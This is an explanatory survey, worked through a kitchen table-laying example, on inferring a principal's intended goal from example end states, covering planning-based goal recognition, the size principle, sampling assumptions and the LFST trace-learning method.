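# Inferring intended goals from examples of end states

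## End states, goals and the task of goal recognition

Inferring intended goals from examples of end states means working out what someone wants from examples of the finished result. Suppose a householder shows a robot photographs of a properly laid table, and the robot has to decide what to bring about. The householder is the principal, the person or organisation whose goal the agent (here, the robot) should serve. Each photograph shows an end-state example, a state of the world that the principal marks as acceptable without specifying the actions that led to it.

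Most of the problem's vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. The most similar problem in that field is goal recognition, which involves inferring an agent's goal from observations of the agent's actions.

### States, actions and goals

Planning researchers describe the world with a list of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment. These facts are called fluents because their values can change. A state gives the value of every fact on the list at one moment. For example, a kitchen might be described by six facts: the cup is on the table, the plate is on the table, the fork is on the table, the vase is intact, the window is closed, and the lamp is on. These allow 2⁶ = 64 states. At the start, the cup, plate and fork are in the cupboard, the vase is intact and the window is closed. The lamp may start on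 or off.

An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, effects, which are the facts it changes, and a cost. Putting the cup on the table has the precondition that the cup is in the cupboard and the effect that it is on the table; its cost, by the usual default, is 1. In STRIPS, a notation that goes back to a planner of 1971, a state *s* is simply the set of facts that are true in it, and an action *a* turns it into

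s′ = (s ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a)

where Add(a) holds the facts the action makes true and Del(a) the facts it makes false. Every other fact keeps its value. Moving the cup does nothing to the window.

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out. Its cost is the sum of the action costs, and an optimal plan has the lowest possible cost. Laying the table takes three actions at a total cost of 3. The agent can place the items in any order, so there are six optimal plans, all of which lead from a given start to the same end state.

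A goal is a condition that some states satisfy, usually a partial list of facts that must hold. The goal "cup, plate and fork on the table" fixes three facts and leaves three free, so 2³ = 8 of the 64 states satisfy it. One of the eight has the vase in pieces, the window open and the lamp off. Exactly one state would satisfy a goal that listed all six facts.

These definitions rest on simplifying assumptions, which Nau (2025) lists in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*: the world is finite and only one agent changes it, actions have certain outcomes, the current state is fully known, and time is not represented explicitly. Nau grants that most real environments violate these assumptions, but considers this acceptable where the resulting errors are infrequent and have no severe consequences. Under these definitions, a plan solves the problem if its last state satisfies the goal, whatever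 happened on the way.

### The standard task: from actions to a goal

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) gave goal recognition the form that most later work follows. The observer has a planning model (the facts, the start state and the available actions), a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of the agent's observed actions, possibly with gaps. The task is to find which candidates explain the actions. Ramírez and Geffner call this planning in reverse, and their first solution was a filter that keeps a candidate if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. In their example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Shortest routes to I and to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the filter removes C.

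The filter cannot rank the survivors, and it throws out the true goal as soon as the agent takes a detour. In a follow-up published in 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with Bayes' rule for goals:

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here G is a candidate goal and O is the observations. P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any observations. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observations if G were the true goal. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observations, and α is the constant that makes the posteriors of all the candidates sum to 1.

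Suppose an observer in the kitchen considers two candidate goals, "cup on the table" and "cup, plate and fork on the table", and sees the agent put out the cup first. An agent that takes only necessary actions, in random order, would do this with probability 1 under the smaller goal and 1/3 under the larger one. With equal priors, the posterior is 3/4 for the smaller goal and 1/4 for the larger. If the observer had initially thought the larger goal nine times as likely, the same action would lower its probability from 9/10 to 3/4. In practice, almost all the difficulty is in estimating the likelihood, which Ramírez and Geffner derive from plan costs computed by a planner. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still models the observer with a prior over goals and a probability of the observed actions given each goal.

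*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on goal recognition in four planning domains, showing them between 10 and 100 per cent of the actions in a hidden plan. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among the candidates the recogniser ranked highest. A conventional recogniser, which checks off steps that any plan for a goal must contain, went from 45 per cent correct with 10 per cent of the actions to 99 per cent with all of them. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, went from 67 to 97 per cent, although with 10 per cent of the actions it returned nearly five goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the conventional method. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stayed near 45 per cent even when given the full plan.

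In that study, GPT-OSS often inferred which facts would be true after the observed actions and compared them with each candidate goal. When actions were missing from the record, it sometimes mistook an intermediate state for the final one.

### When the only evidence is a finished state

Gusmão and colleagues follow what they call the standard assumption, that observations are actions "rather than state snapshots". The kitchen problem does not make this assumption, because the principal gives the agent three photographs instead. All three show the cup, plate and fork on the table, the vase intact and the window closed. The lamp is on in the first and third photographs and off in the second. Assuming the agent can read all six facts off each photograph without error, it has two distinct states to reason from, because the first and third photographs record the same state.

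A photograph doesn't show the sequence of actions that led to the end state. It would look the same whichever of the six orders someone laid the table in, and even if they had opened the window to air the room and then shut it. The agent may also not know what the room looked like before each photograph, whereas the standard goal recognition task supplies the start state.

A state that the principal has correctly marked as acceptable already satisfies the goal, whatever the goal is. An observer who watches someone at work, by contrast, may see them before they have reached the goal.

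The principal also chose the evidence deliberately. In *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi and Pereira distinguish keyhole, intended and obstructed recognition. In keyhole recognition, which most research assumes, the observed agent does not know that anyone is watching. In intended recognition it knows and usually cooperates, and in obstructed recognition it knows and interferes. Photographs that a principal has selected for the agent's benefit belong with intended recognition, so the agent has some reason to ask why the principal chose these three photographs.

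Some goal recognition methods take a series of observed states as input. Meneguzzi and Pereira describe these methods and remark that computer vision may report the condition of objects more reliably than it identifies actions. Ramírez and Geffner had already suggested in their 2009 paper that an observed fact could be encoded as a dummy action with the fact as both its precondition and its effect. Including this action in a plan records that the fact held at some point, but not that the work was finished then or that anyone approved of the result, which are the two things that make a photograph informative about a goal.

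Bayes' rule still applies, with O now standing for the photographs. The likelihood becomes the probability that a principal with goal G would have supplied these three, which depends on how the principal got them. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) proves a version of this point for robot learning. It shows that success examples and a record of how the world responds to actions are not enough to determine how likely a given state is to count as success without an assumption about how often the user visited each state.

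### Four ways to specify the task

A principal who wants the table laid could give the agent any of the following:

- a written goal condition, such as "cup, plate and fork on the table";
- one exact target state, with all six facts to be reproduced;
- several end-state examples, like the three photographs;
- one or more demonstrations, meaning recorded sequences of states and actions that reach an acceptable outcome.

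A single photograph could be a target state or an example, and the agent will behave differently depending on which it takes it to be. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, measured what the wrong reading costs. Their robots learn from recorded movement by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the robot happened to reach as though it had been the goal all along. The usual practice in recent benchmarks is to make the whole state the goal, so that a robot placing a cube must also reproduce the position of its own arm, the state of its gripper and various velocities. Vélez García and colleagues add a query *q*, a string of ones and zeros that marks which variables count. With a reference state *g*, the goal becomes a set of states:

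𝒢(g, q) = { s′ : q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g }

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so any variable with a zero in *q* drops out of the comparison. In the kitchen, a query with ones for the cup, plate and fork turns one photograph into the eight-state goal above. With queries, average success across the manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms rose from 24.5 to 55.0 per cent. A version trained only on the variables in the official task reached 60.6 per cent. In a simple maze, where the state contains little besides the robot's position, the three methods scored within half a point of each other. This makes it fairly clear that irrelevant variables caused the low success on the manipulation tasks. But in these experiments someone supplies the query. An agent given only photographs has to infer which facts matter, because the same photograph belongs to a different goal set under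 each possible query.

Several examples help with this because they can differ. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their method, given one success state, reduces to reaching that state, while a collection of success states lets the user indicate that there are many ways to succeed. In the kitchen example, the principal accepted the room both with the lamp on and with it off, so either is compatible with the goal.

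Demonstrations carry the most information and often include the goal. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), where a robot learns symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, each demonstration consists of the objects present, a trajectory of states and actions, and a written list of facts that are all true at once only in the last state. Some interfaces fall between the four kinds. Users of *ImageInThat* (2025) instruct a kitchen robot by filling a timeline with edited images, which gives a series of states without actions.

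### Why a principal would choose examples

The principal can often recognise success without being able to produce it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made handling such cases the first requirement for their method of training agents on human judgements. One of their examples was a robot that cleans a table. It is unclear how to write a suitable measure of success in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough one tends to produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task does not solve the problem when the robot's body is very unlike a human one. Eysenbach and colleagues add that a user may have two arms where the robot has one, or may find pictures of the finished job on the internet.

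In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made this observation an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted an exception for tasks whose outcome is a bare yes or no, where looking at the answer does not help anyone judge whether it is correct. A laid table is easy to evaluate because nearly everything that makes it acceptable is visible.

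People make mistakes in writing down goals more often than one might expect. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people use linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. They found that learners and researchers made similar errors, most often when turning English into formulas. *STL* (2023) reports tests in which people found such specifications hard to interpret and experts overestimated how readable they were. Both results concern order and timing, so they don't apply to someone who only needs to list three items of tableware. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) is closer to that case. It found that specifications inferred from how people placed objects had an advantage over ones the same kind of user wrote directly. Participants often left things out in ordinary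 language too, though matching their sentences to formal conditions took some subjective judgement.

However, Christiano and colleagues found that people took hardly longer to compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour than to compare single states, and that the agent learned significantly more from the clips. A principal who supplies only end states leaves out whatever additional information such clips would provide.

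The kitchen photographs leave three things open. The first is side effects, which are changes the agent makes that the stated goal neither requires nor forbids. The vase is intact and the window closed in every photograph, as they were at the start, and the principal may have insisted on both or never thought about either. The second is the path. The agent could open the window while it works and close it before it finishes, and the final state would look the same. The third is timing. The photographs don't show by when the table had to be ready or how long it had to stay that way. Learning systems built around target states share these limits. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) represents goals as desired states or observations, and excludes conditions on order and time unless someone can translate them into observable states, waypoints or properties of the trajectory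 that a rule can check.

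## Which goals fit a set of examples

Without a model of actions, inferring the goal from the three photographs is a concept learning problem. In machine learning, concept learning means finding a rule that separates the members of a category from everything else. Here the category is the set of acceptable kitchens, and the agent has to decide which states belong to it besides the three in the photographs.

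### Counting the candidates

Suppose the goal is a conjunction, a list of facts joined by "and". It can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it free, so six facts allow 3⁶ = 729 goals. One photograph reduces these to 2⁶ = 64, because a goal that fits the photograph can only require each fact to be as shown or leave it free. The 64 range from a goal that lists all six facts to the empty goal, which every state satisfies.

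The second photograph has the lamp off, so no goal that mentions the lamp fits both, and 2⁵ = 32 goals remain. The third shows the same things as the first, so it eliminates no more goals. The most specific remaining goal lists everything the photographs share: cup, plate and fork on the table, vase intact, window closed. Less specific ones include "cup, plate and fork on the table" and "window closed".

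This count depends heavily on restricting goals to conjunctions. If any set of states could be a goal, there would be 2⁶⁴ goals, and 2⁶² of them would contain both photographed states. Any other state would belong to exactly half of those, so the photographs would not help the agent judge rooms it had not seen. The restriction also has a drawback, since no single conjunction can express the goal of a principal who would accept either a fork or a spoon.

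### Why a more general goal always survives

A state that satisfies a goal also satisfies any goal with only some of the same requirements. Acceptable examples can therefore eliminate goals that are too specific, as the second photograph did with those that constrained the lamp, but never goals that are too general, such as the empty goal. A rejected example can eliminate goals that are too general. If the principal rejected a photograph of a room identical to the first except for an open window, that would eliminate the 16 goals that allow the window to be open or closed, leaving 16 that require it to be closed.

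The mathematician E. Mark Gold studied the general problem in 1967 under the name of identification in the limit. The learner knows the possible targets, reads an endless stream of examples of one of them, and must eventually settle on the right answer and never change it. Li, Jiang and colleagues restate the main results in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026). A learner can succeed on any countable collection of targets if every example is labeled as belonging or not belonging, but some quite simple collections are impossible to learn from positive examples alone.

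*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof that no learner can always settle on the right goal when the candidates include an endless chain of ever wider goals and one that covers them all. Take the goals "at most one cup on the table", "at most two cups" and so on, plus "any number of cups". Someone who wants to defeat the learner shows it tables with at most one cup until it settles on "at most one", then tables with at most two until it settles on "at most two", and so on. If the learner keeps up, it changes its answer forever, even though the whole stream is a fair set of examples of "any number". If it instead settles on "any number", it is also wrong, because the stream can then stay at the current limit for good. Johnson stresses that the argument covers every possible learner, including one that prefers simple hypotheses or treats the absence of a certain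 kind of example as a clue. He also thinks the theorem has little bearing on how children learn language, because it requires success on every possible stream, however odd, and sets no time limit.

The kitchen has only 729 candidate goals, so they can't form an endless chain. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that learning from positive examples can succeed exactly when each candidate has a tell-tale, a finite set of its own examples that no strictly narrower candidate also covers. For "cup, plate and fork on the table", two photographs of a laid table form a tell-tale if one shows the vase intact, the window closed and the lamp on, and the other shows the vase broken, the window open and the lamp off. After seeing both, a learner that always picks the most specific goal that fits would be right from then on. Gold's setting guarantees that every acceptable state eventually appears, but a set of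 three photographs may leave out the ones the learner needs, especially since few people would break a vase just to show that its condition doesn't matter.

Later work requires less of the learner. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) lets the learner keep a list of *k* guesses. It generalises Angluin's condition to this case and describes collections for which *k* guesses are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) contrasts identification, which requires the whole target, with generation, which requires only correct new examples. As Li and colleagues recount, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that generation is always possible for a countable collection of infinite targets, even where identification is not.

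This looks promising for a robot, which has to produce an acceptable room but need not name the goal. In the kitchen, however, only the two photographed states satisfy all 32 surviving goals. The robot can safely copy either one, but if it can't do so exactly, perhaps because the window has jammed open, it has to judge which facts matter.

### The size principle

One way to rank the 32 goals is to ask how surprising the photographs would be under each. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the true category, with every member equally likely. If a hypothesis *h* covers |h| possibilities, the likelihood of *n* examples *X* that all fit it is

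P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

and it is zero if any example falls outside *h*. A narrower hypothesis therefore gains on a wider one with every example that fits both. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Spencer, Perone and colleagues quote an illustration by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum about a learner who hears the invented word "fep" applied to four dogs, all Dalmatians. If the word meant dogs in general and the four were a random sample, this would be a suspicious coincidence.

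In the kitchen example, each fact that a goal requires halves the number of states that satisfy it. Adding one of the five shared facts to the goal therefore doubles the probability of each photograph and multiplies the likelihood of all three by 2³ = 8. With a uniform prior over the 32 goals, each shared fact has a probability of 8/9 of being in the goal. The calculation treats the five facts as independent, so the probability that all five are in the goal is (8/9)⁵, about 0.55. The probability that the goal is only "cup, plate and fork on the table" is 8³/9⁵, which is less than 1 per cent.

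People generalise in roughly this way in simple tasks. Tenenbaum showed six subjects between 2 and 50 dots on a screen, told them the dots were random examples of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels, and asked them to guess the rectangle that covered the full healthy range. Their rectangles extended further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were more dots. A rule that always picks the smallest rectangle containing the dots predicts no extension, and a Bayesian model without the size principle predicts the same extension however many dots there are.

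The result is unsatisfactory for the kitchen because the closed window gets the same 8/9 as the cup, although only the cup had to be moved. The formula has no term for the start state. Adding the start state as an example of an unacceptable room doesn't help, because it eliminates the four goals that require none of the three items but only raises the cup from 0.889 to 0.890 and leaves the window at exactly 8/9.

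### How the examples were drawn

The factor of 8 comes entirely from assuming that the photographs are random draws from the acceptable states, which psychologists call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, a process unrelated to the goal selects the states, and they are labeled afterwards. For instance, a camera might photograph the kitchen at three arbitrary moments, and the principal might then approve or reject each picture. Approval then only rules out goals that the approved pictures don't satisfy. The 32 surviving goals remain equally probable, so each shared fact still has a 1/2 probability of being in the goal, and the probability that all five are in it is 1/32.

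Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, treat strong and weak sampling as the two ends of a scale. Their model gives each example a probability θ of being strongly sampled:

P(x | h, θ) = (1 − θ) / |X| + θ / |h|

Here *x* is an example that fits *h*, and |X| is the number of all possible items, 64 for the kitchen. Applied to the three photographs, the formula gives these values:

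| Sampling assumption | Each shared fact is in the goal | All five are in the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (θ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| θ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Strong (θ = 1) | 0.89 | 0.55 |

Even a one-in-ten chance that each photograph is a random draw from the goal takes the agent more than halfway from weak to strong sampling.

Navarro and colleagues motivate the scale with the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all at about 4.5 per cent alcohol. A learner who treated them as four independent draws would be very surprised by a Belgian beer of 8.5 per cent, but all four are Australian and two are the same beer. The kitchen photographs have a similar problem, because the first and third record the same state. If those two were taken on the same evening, there are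 only two independent draws. The factor for each shared fact then falls from 8 to 4, and the probability that all five shared facts are in the goal falls from 0.55 to 0.33.

A more realistic version of strong sampling partly solves the window problem. Suppose the camera photographs the kitchen at random moments and the agent sees only the pictures that the principal approves. All of these pictures show states that satisfy the goal, but states that are common in the kitchen turn up more often. The likelihood of a photograph is then the ordinary frequency of its state divided by the total frequency of all the states that satisfy the goal. If the window is closed 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other facts, requiring it closed multiplies the likelihood of three photographs by only (1/0.9)³, or 1.37, and the probability that the goal includes this requirement drops from 0.89 to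 0.58. If a cup is on the table 10 per cent of the time, requiring it there multiplies the likelihood by 1,000. This is a clear improvement, but it needs frequencies that the photographs don't supply, a gap that Eysenbach and colleagues proved for robot learning. The frequencies also describe the kitchen in general, so if the window is usually open but happened to be closed on the evenings in question, the agent will conclude that it matters, even if nobody touched it.

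Evidence on which assumption people make is mixed. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people's generalisations fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, with large differences between individuals. Fernbach's *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was made explicit, but not consistently. Xu and Tenenbaum reported that learners generalise a new word much more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher picks the example. Lewis and Frank repeated that study five times and found a smaller effect in the same direction when they pooled the results. An agent that assumes its principal follows one of these models exactly will probably be wrong about many principals.

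A principal who selects photographs to teach the agent isn't choosing them at random. *Sampling assumptions* describes an experiment in which one person teaches another the position of a hidden rectangle by showing points inside it, and the most informative points are at the corners. The equivalent in the kitchen is a pair of photographs that differ in everything the principal doesn't care about. An agent that expects such teaching would infer that the principal changed the lamp to show that its state doesn't matter, and kept the window the same because its state does. The inference is weaker for the vase, because varying it would mean breaking it.

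### Learning From Successful Traces

Examples of states that don't satisfy the goal would resolve much of this ambiguity, and a demonstration contains some without anyone having to label them. If an agent stops as soon as it reaches its goal, every earlier state did not satisfy that goal. *Inferring Agents' Goals from Observing Successful Traces* (Lorthioir, Inoue and Bourgne, 2021) uses this in a method called Learning From Successful Traces (LFST). For each such demonstration, or trace, LFST takes the final state as a positive example and all earlier states, including the start, as negative ones. It outputs a disjunction of conjunctions, such as "(cup and fork) or (cup and spoon)", so it can represent an agent with several alternative goals.

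The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a positive state that no conjunction found so far covers.
2. List every conjunction of facts that this state satisfies.
3. Try them from the most general to the most specific, giving preference to those that cover more of the positive states.
4. Discard any conjunction that covers a negative state, and add the first survivor to the hypothesis.
5. Repeat until the hypothesis covers every positive state.

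The search succeeds whenever no state is both positive and negative, because the complete description of a state covers that state and no other. Listing the conjunctions is the slow part, since *N* yes/no facts give 2ᴺ conjunctions per state. The running time grows as the number of positives times the number of negatives times 2ᴺ. Six facts give 64 conjunctions per state, and thirty would give about a billion.

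Suppose the agent gets the full trace behind each kitchen photograph, with the vase, window and lamp unchanged throughout. In the first trace, someone puts out the cup, then the plate, then the fork. No intermediate state has the fork on the table, so LFST run on this trace alone returns "fork on the table". In the second trace, the order is plate, fork, cup. One intermediate state now has the fork on the table without the cup, so the hypothesis becomes "cup and fork on the table". If the third trace ends with the plate, every pair of items has appeared in an intermediate state, so LFST returns "cup, plate and fork on the table". LFST leaves the vase and window out of the hypothesis because it prefers general conjunctions, and requiring them would not exclude any negative state. The traces contain no evidence that the principal would accept a broken vase.

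Lorthioir and colleagues tested LFST in three small environments. In GridWorld, an agent walks to a dead end in a 16 × 16 maze. In CubeWorld, it stacks three particular blocks in order, and in 421World, it rolls four dice until they include a 4, a 2 and a 1. They compared LFST with C4.5, a standard method for building decision trees, and MGI, an older concept learner that starts from the examples and generalises only as far as necessary. Each program learned from 70 per cent of the states and classified the rest. The figures are averages over 200 runs. Recall is the percentage of true goal states that a program identified.

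| Environment | Measure | LFST | C4.5 | MGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GridWorld | Accuracy, all data | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| | Recall, all data | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.1 |
| | Recall, 88% of data missing | 77.6 | 93.4 | 47.7 |
| CubeWorld | Accuracy, all data | 100.0 | 98.5 | 89.7 |
| | Recall, all data | 100.0 | 98.5 | 22.0 |
| | Recall, 88% of data missing | 62.3 | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| 421World | Accuracy, all data | 99.5 | 90.9 | 81.6 |
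| | Recall, all data | 97.7 | 83.4 | 11.3 |
| | Recall, 88% of data missing | 56.1 | 51.2 | 36.5 |

Accuracy overstates how well all three programs perform, because most of the states are negative. In 421World there were 200 positive and 882 negative examples, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 81.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly MGI's score. With full data, LFST had much higher recall than MGI. It also had higher recall than C4.5, except in GridWorld, where the two tied. When most of the data was missing, C4.5 performed better in GridWorld and CubeWorld, but it returns only a yes or no for each state, not a formula for the goal. MGI was about seven times faster than LFST in CubeWorld, which has twelve variables.

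Lorthioir and colleagues also measured how far each formula was from the agent's actual goals by counting the conditions that differed. In GridWorld, LFST was closer than MGI until about 60 per cent of the data was missing. After that it was further away, because too few negative states were left to contradict its over-general conjunctions.

The extreme case is a principal who supplies only end states. With no negative examples, LFST accepts the first conjunction it tries, which contains one fact or none. "Vase intact" fits all three photographs, but an agent with that goal could leave the table bare. MGI generalises as little as possible, so it would return all five shared facts. Nothing in the photographs supports one answer over the other, so the result depends on whether the algorithm prefers general or specific goals.

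Each trace yields more negatives if we assume the agent is competent enough to take any single step that would reach its goal. Then, whenever a step does not end in success, every other state the agent could have reached with that step is also not a goal state. In a 4 × 4 maze, this assumption raised the number of negatives from 776 to 2,074 and brought the inferred goals closer to the real ones. For the first kitchen trace, it changes the inferred goal from "fork on the table" to "plate and fork on the table".

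Lorthioir and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of LFST. It can't infer a goal that the agent never reached, and in practice it is often hard to tell when an agent has reached one. They consider the second limit the method's main weakness, but it doesn't apply to end-state examples, because the principal has marked the states. They also suggest using LFST to produce the list of candidate goals that Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser needs as input.

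### Keeping only what changed

A simpler rule requires only one earlier state. It compares the start with the end and keeps only the facts that changed. If the cup, plate and fork began in the cupboard, the rule returns "cup, plate and fork on the table". It excludes the vase and window because they are the same at the start and the end, and the lamp because its final state varies between photographs.

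The rule fails when something the principal wants was already in place. If the cup was on the table before anyone started, the rule returns "plate and fork on the table". The next time the agent starts with an empty table, it will leave the cup in the cupboard. The rule also leaves the closed window out of the goal, even if the principal insists on keeping it closed.

Changes can also be irrelevant to the goal. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025) describes a system that derives a goal from the differences between the start and end of one demonstration, because the final state alone is not enough. In the paper's example, a user pours milk into a bowl. The bowl is fuller at the end, but the milk carton is also emptier, and the user may have nudged the bowl while pouring. The system asks the user which of the changed objects matter, which of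 their changed properties matter, and what range of values is acceptable. After ten questions, it arrived at the goal of a liquid container holding between 0.28 and 0.32 litres. The questions cover only things that changed, so they don't prompt the user to mention a vase that stayed where it was.

A better version of the rule uses several pairs of start and end states. It keeps a fact if its final value is the same in every pair and it changed in at least one. A cup that was already on the table one evening stays in the goal if someone had to fetch it on another. Likewise, the rule keeps the closed window if it was open before one of the photographs and closed by the time the principal took it. This is a better reason to keep it than the size principle offers, since someone apparently made the effort to close it.

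## Weighing candidate goals with a planner

Changed facts are better evidence of a goal than unchanged ones because changing them takes effort. Someone who only wanted a cup on the table had no reason to fetch a plate and a fork as well. For each candidate goal, a planner can calculate how much effort the observed behaviour would have taken an agent with that goal, and whether the agent could have reached the goal with less effort.

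### From a filter to a probability

The 2009 filter checks whether any optimal plan for a goal includes the observed actions. There can be too many optimal plans to check one by one, so Ramírez and Geffner turn the observations into extra goals. Each observed action gets a copy that also switches on its own marker, and every copy after the first requires the previous marker to be on. A plan that ends with all the markers on therefore contains the observed actions in the right order. A planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal, with and without the markers, and the filter keeps the goal if the two costs are equal.

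In one example, an agent starts with a stack of six lettered blocks and may want to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes 14 actions. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up from the table. Only "tray" can be spelled in 14 actions by a plan that includes all three observed actions, so the filter removes the other two words.

This exact method took 20 to 24 minutes on average for problems with about 20 candidate words. A rough estimate without search took less than 0.4 seconds. Its set of surviving goals overlapped with the exact set by 74 to 94 per cent, depending on how many actions the observer saw.

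The 2010 paper begins with a case in which the filter fails completely. An agent on an 11 × 11 grid is heading for one of six places, A to F, moving straight at a cost of 1 or diagonally at a cost of √2. It reaches E by a roundabout route that doesn't fit a shortest path to any of the six, so the filter removes them all. Ramírez and Geffner therefore calculate two costs for each goal, that of the cheapest plan that includes the observations and that of the cheapest plan that does not:

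Δ = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

After six steps, the shortest path to A has length 7 + 3√2 (about 11.2) with the observed moves and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.1) without them, so Δ is about 3.2. For C, Δ is only about 0.8, so C is the more likely destination at that point. By the eleventh step, E is clearly the most likely destination.

To turn Δ into a likelihood, they assume that an agent with goal G produces the observations with a probability proportional to exp(−β · cost(G with O)), and fails to produce them with a probability proportional to exp(−β · cost(G without O)). The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

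P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The rationality parameter β measures how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. If β is zero, the agent ignores costs and every goal gets a likelihood of 1/2. A goal also gets a likelihood of 1/2 if including the observations in a plan doesn't change the cost of reaching it. If every plan for a goal contains the observations, Δ is −∞ and the likelihood is 1.

The formula compares the observed behaviour with plans that avoid it, whereas the filter compares it with the best plan of any kind. Ramírez and Geffner explain this choice with an agent that can only move horizontally and vertically, and whose first move is up. Three possible destinations lie above it, but only the middle one is directly above. Moving up is on a shortest path to all three, so the filter can't distinguish between them. An agent going to either side could equally well have started sideways,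 but one going to the middle would have taken a longer path by doing so. The upward move is therefore more likely if the agent is going to the middle destination, and the formula ranks that destination first.

The method needs no special planner. The same markers work for both costs, since one planning problem requires the last marker to be on and the other requires it to be off. Each goal takes two planner calls, so a list of 20 goals takes 40.

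### What the formula assumes

The formula makes the usual assumptions of classical planning, such as a known start state. It also assumes that agents are more likely to follow low-cost plans than high-cost ones, an assumption Ramírez and Geffner consider very reasonable.

They are more cautious about a further assumption, that the cheapest plan dominates the sum over plans. Strictly, the likelihood of the observations is the total probability of all plans that contain them, but the formula considers only the cheapest plan that contains them and the cheapest that does not. Suppose a goal has four equally cheap plans and only one of them contains the observations. An agent choosing among them at random would produce the observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives 1/2. Ramírez and Geffner defend the approximation for cases where cheap plans are much more likely than expensive ones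 and the best plans with and without the observations are unique or differ in cost. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, a 2016 method by Sohrabi and colleagues instead uses the probabilities of several of the best plans for each goal.

The formula can also lose information about order. In the earlier example of an agent that puts out the cup first, assuming a random order made "cup on the table" three times as likely as "cup, plate and fork on the table". Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives both goals a likelihood of 1, because every plan for either goal puts the cup on the table at some point. Seeing the cup placed first therefore doesn't change their relative probabilities.

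### How ambiguity shrinks as more actions are seen

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method in six domains with equal priors, showing the recogniser between 10 and 100 per cent of the actions in a hidden plan. With an optimal planner, the average number of goals tied for first place changed as follows in three of the domains:

| Actions observed | Block Words (20 goals) | Logistics (10 goals) | Kitchen (3 goals) |
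| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.00 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 3.25 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 2.23 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 70% | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

In Block Words, where the agent builds a tower that spells a word, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first, and almost all the ambiguity came from missing observations. In Kitchen, which is a different domain from the laid-table example, the agent prepares breakfast, lunch or dinner. The observer sees it take objects and use appliances, but not the steps that turn the ingredients into a meal. Even when the observer had seen every observable action, an average of 1.47 of the three meals remained tied for first. This is probably because the meals share ingredients and appliances, so more observations of the same kind would not separate them.

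The quality of the planner also matters, because an error in either cost carries over into Δ. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took about 53 seconds per Block Words problem, compared with 20 to 35 minutes for the optimal one. The fast planner never ranked the true word first with 10 per cent of the actions observed, and ranked it first 73 per cent of the time with all of them observed. When given four minutes to improve its plans, it matched the optimal planner with 30 per cent or more of the actions observed.

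### Adapting the method to a final state

All these tests used observed actions, and a photograph contains none. The 2009 paper's dummy actions for observed facts only record that a fact held at some point. The adaptation below is an original construction for the kitchen example and comes from neither paper. It makes the facts hold at the end:

1. Add a fact, "still working", that is true at the start and that every ordinary action requires.
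2. Add a free action, "stop", that makes "still working" false. Nothing can follow it.
3. Require every plan to end with "stop", at a moment when the goal holds.
4. Treat the photograph as an observation that the agent stopped in a state with exactly these six facts.

Cost(G with O) is then the lowest cost of any plan for G that stops in the photographed state, and cost(G without O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that stops in a different state. If the photographed state doesn't satisfy G, no plan for G can stop there, so the likelihood is zero. The method therefore removes the same goals as the simple consistency test.

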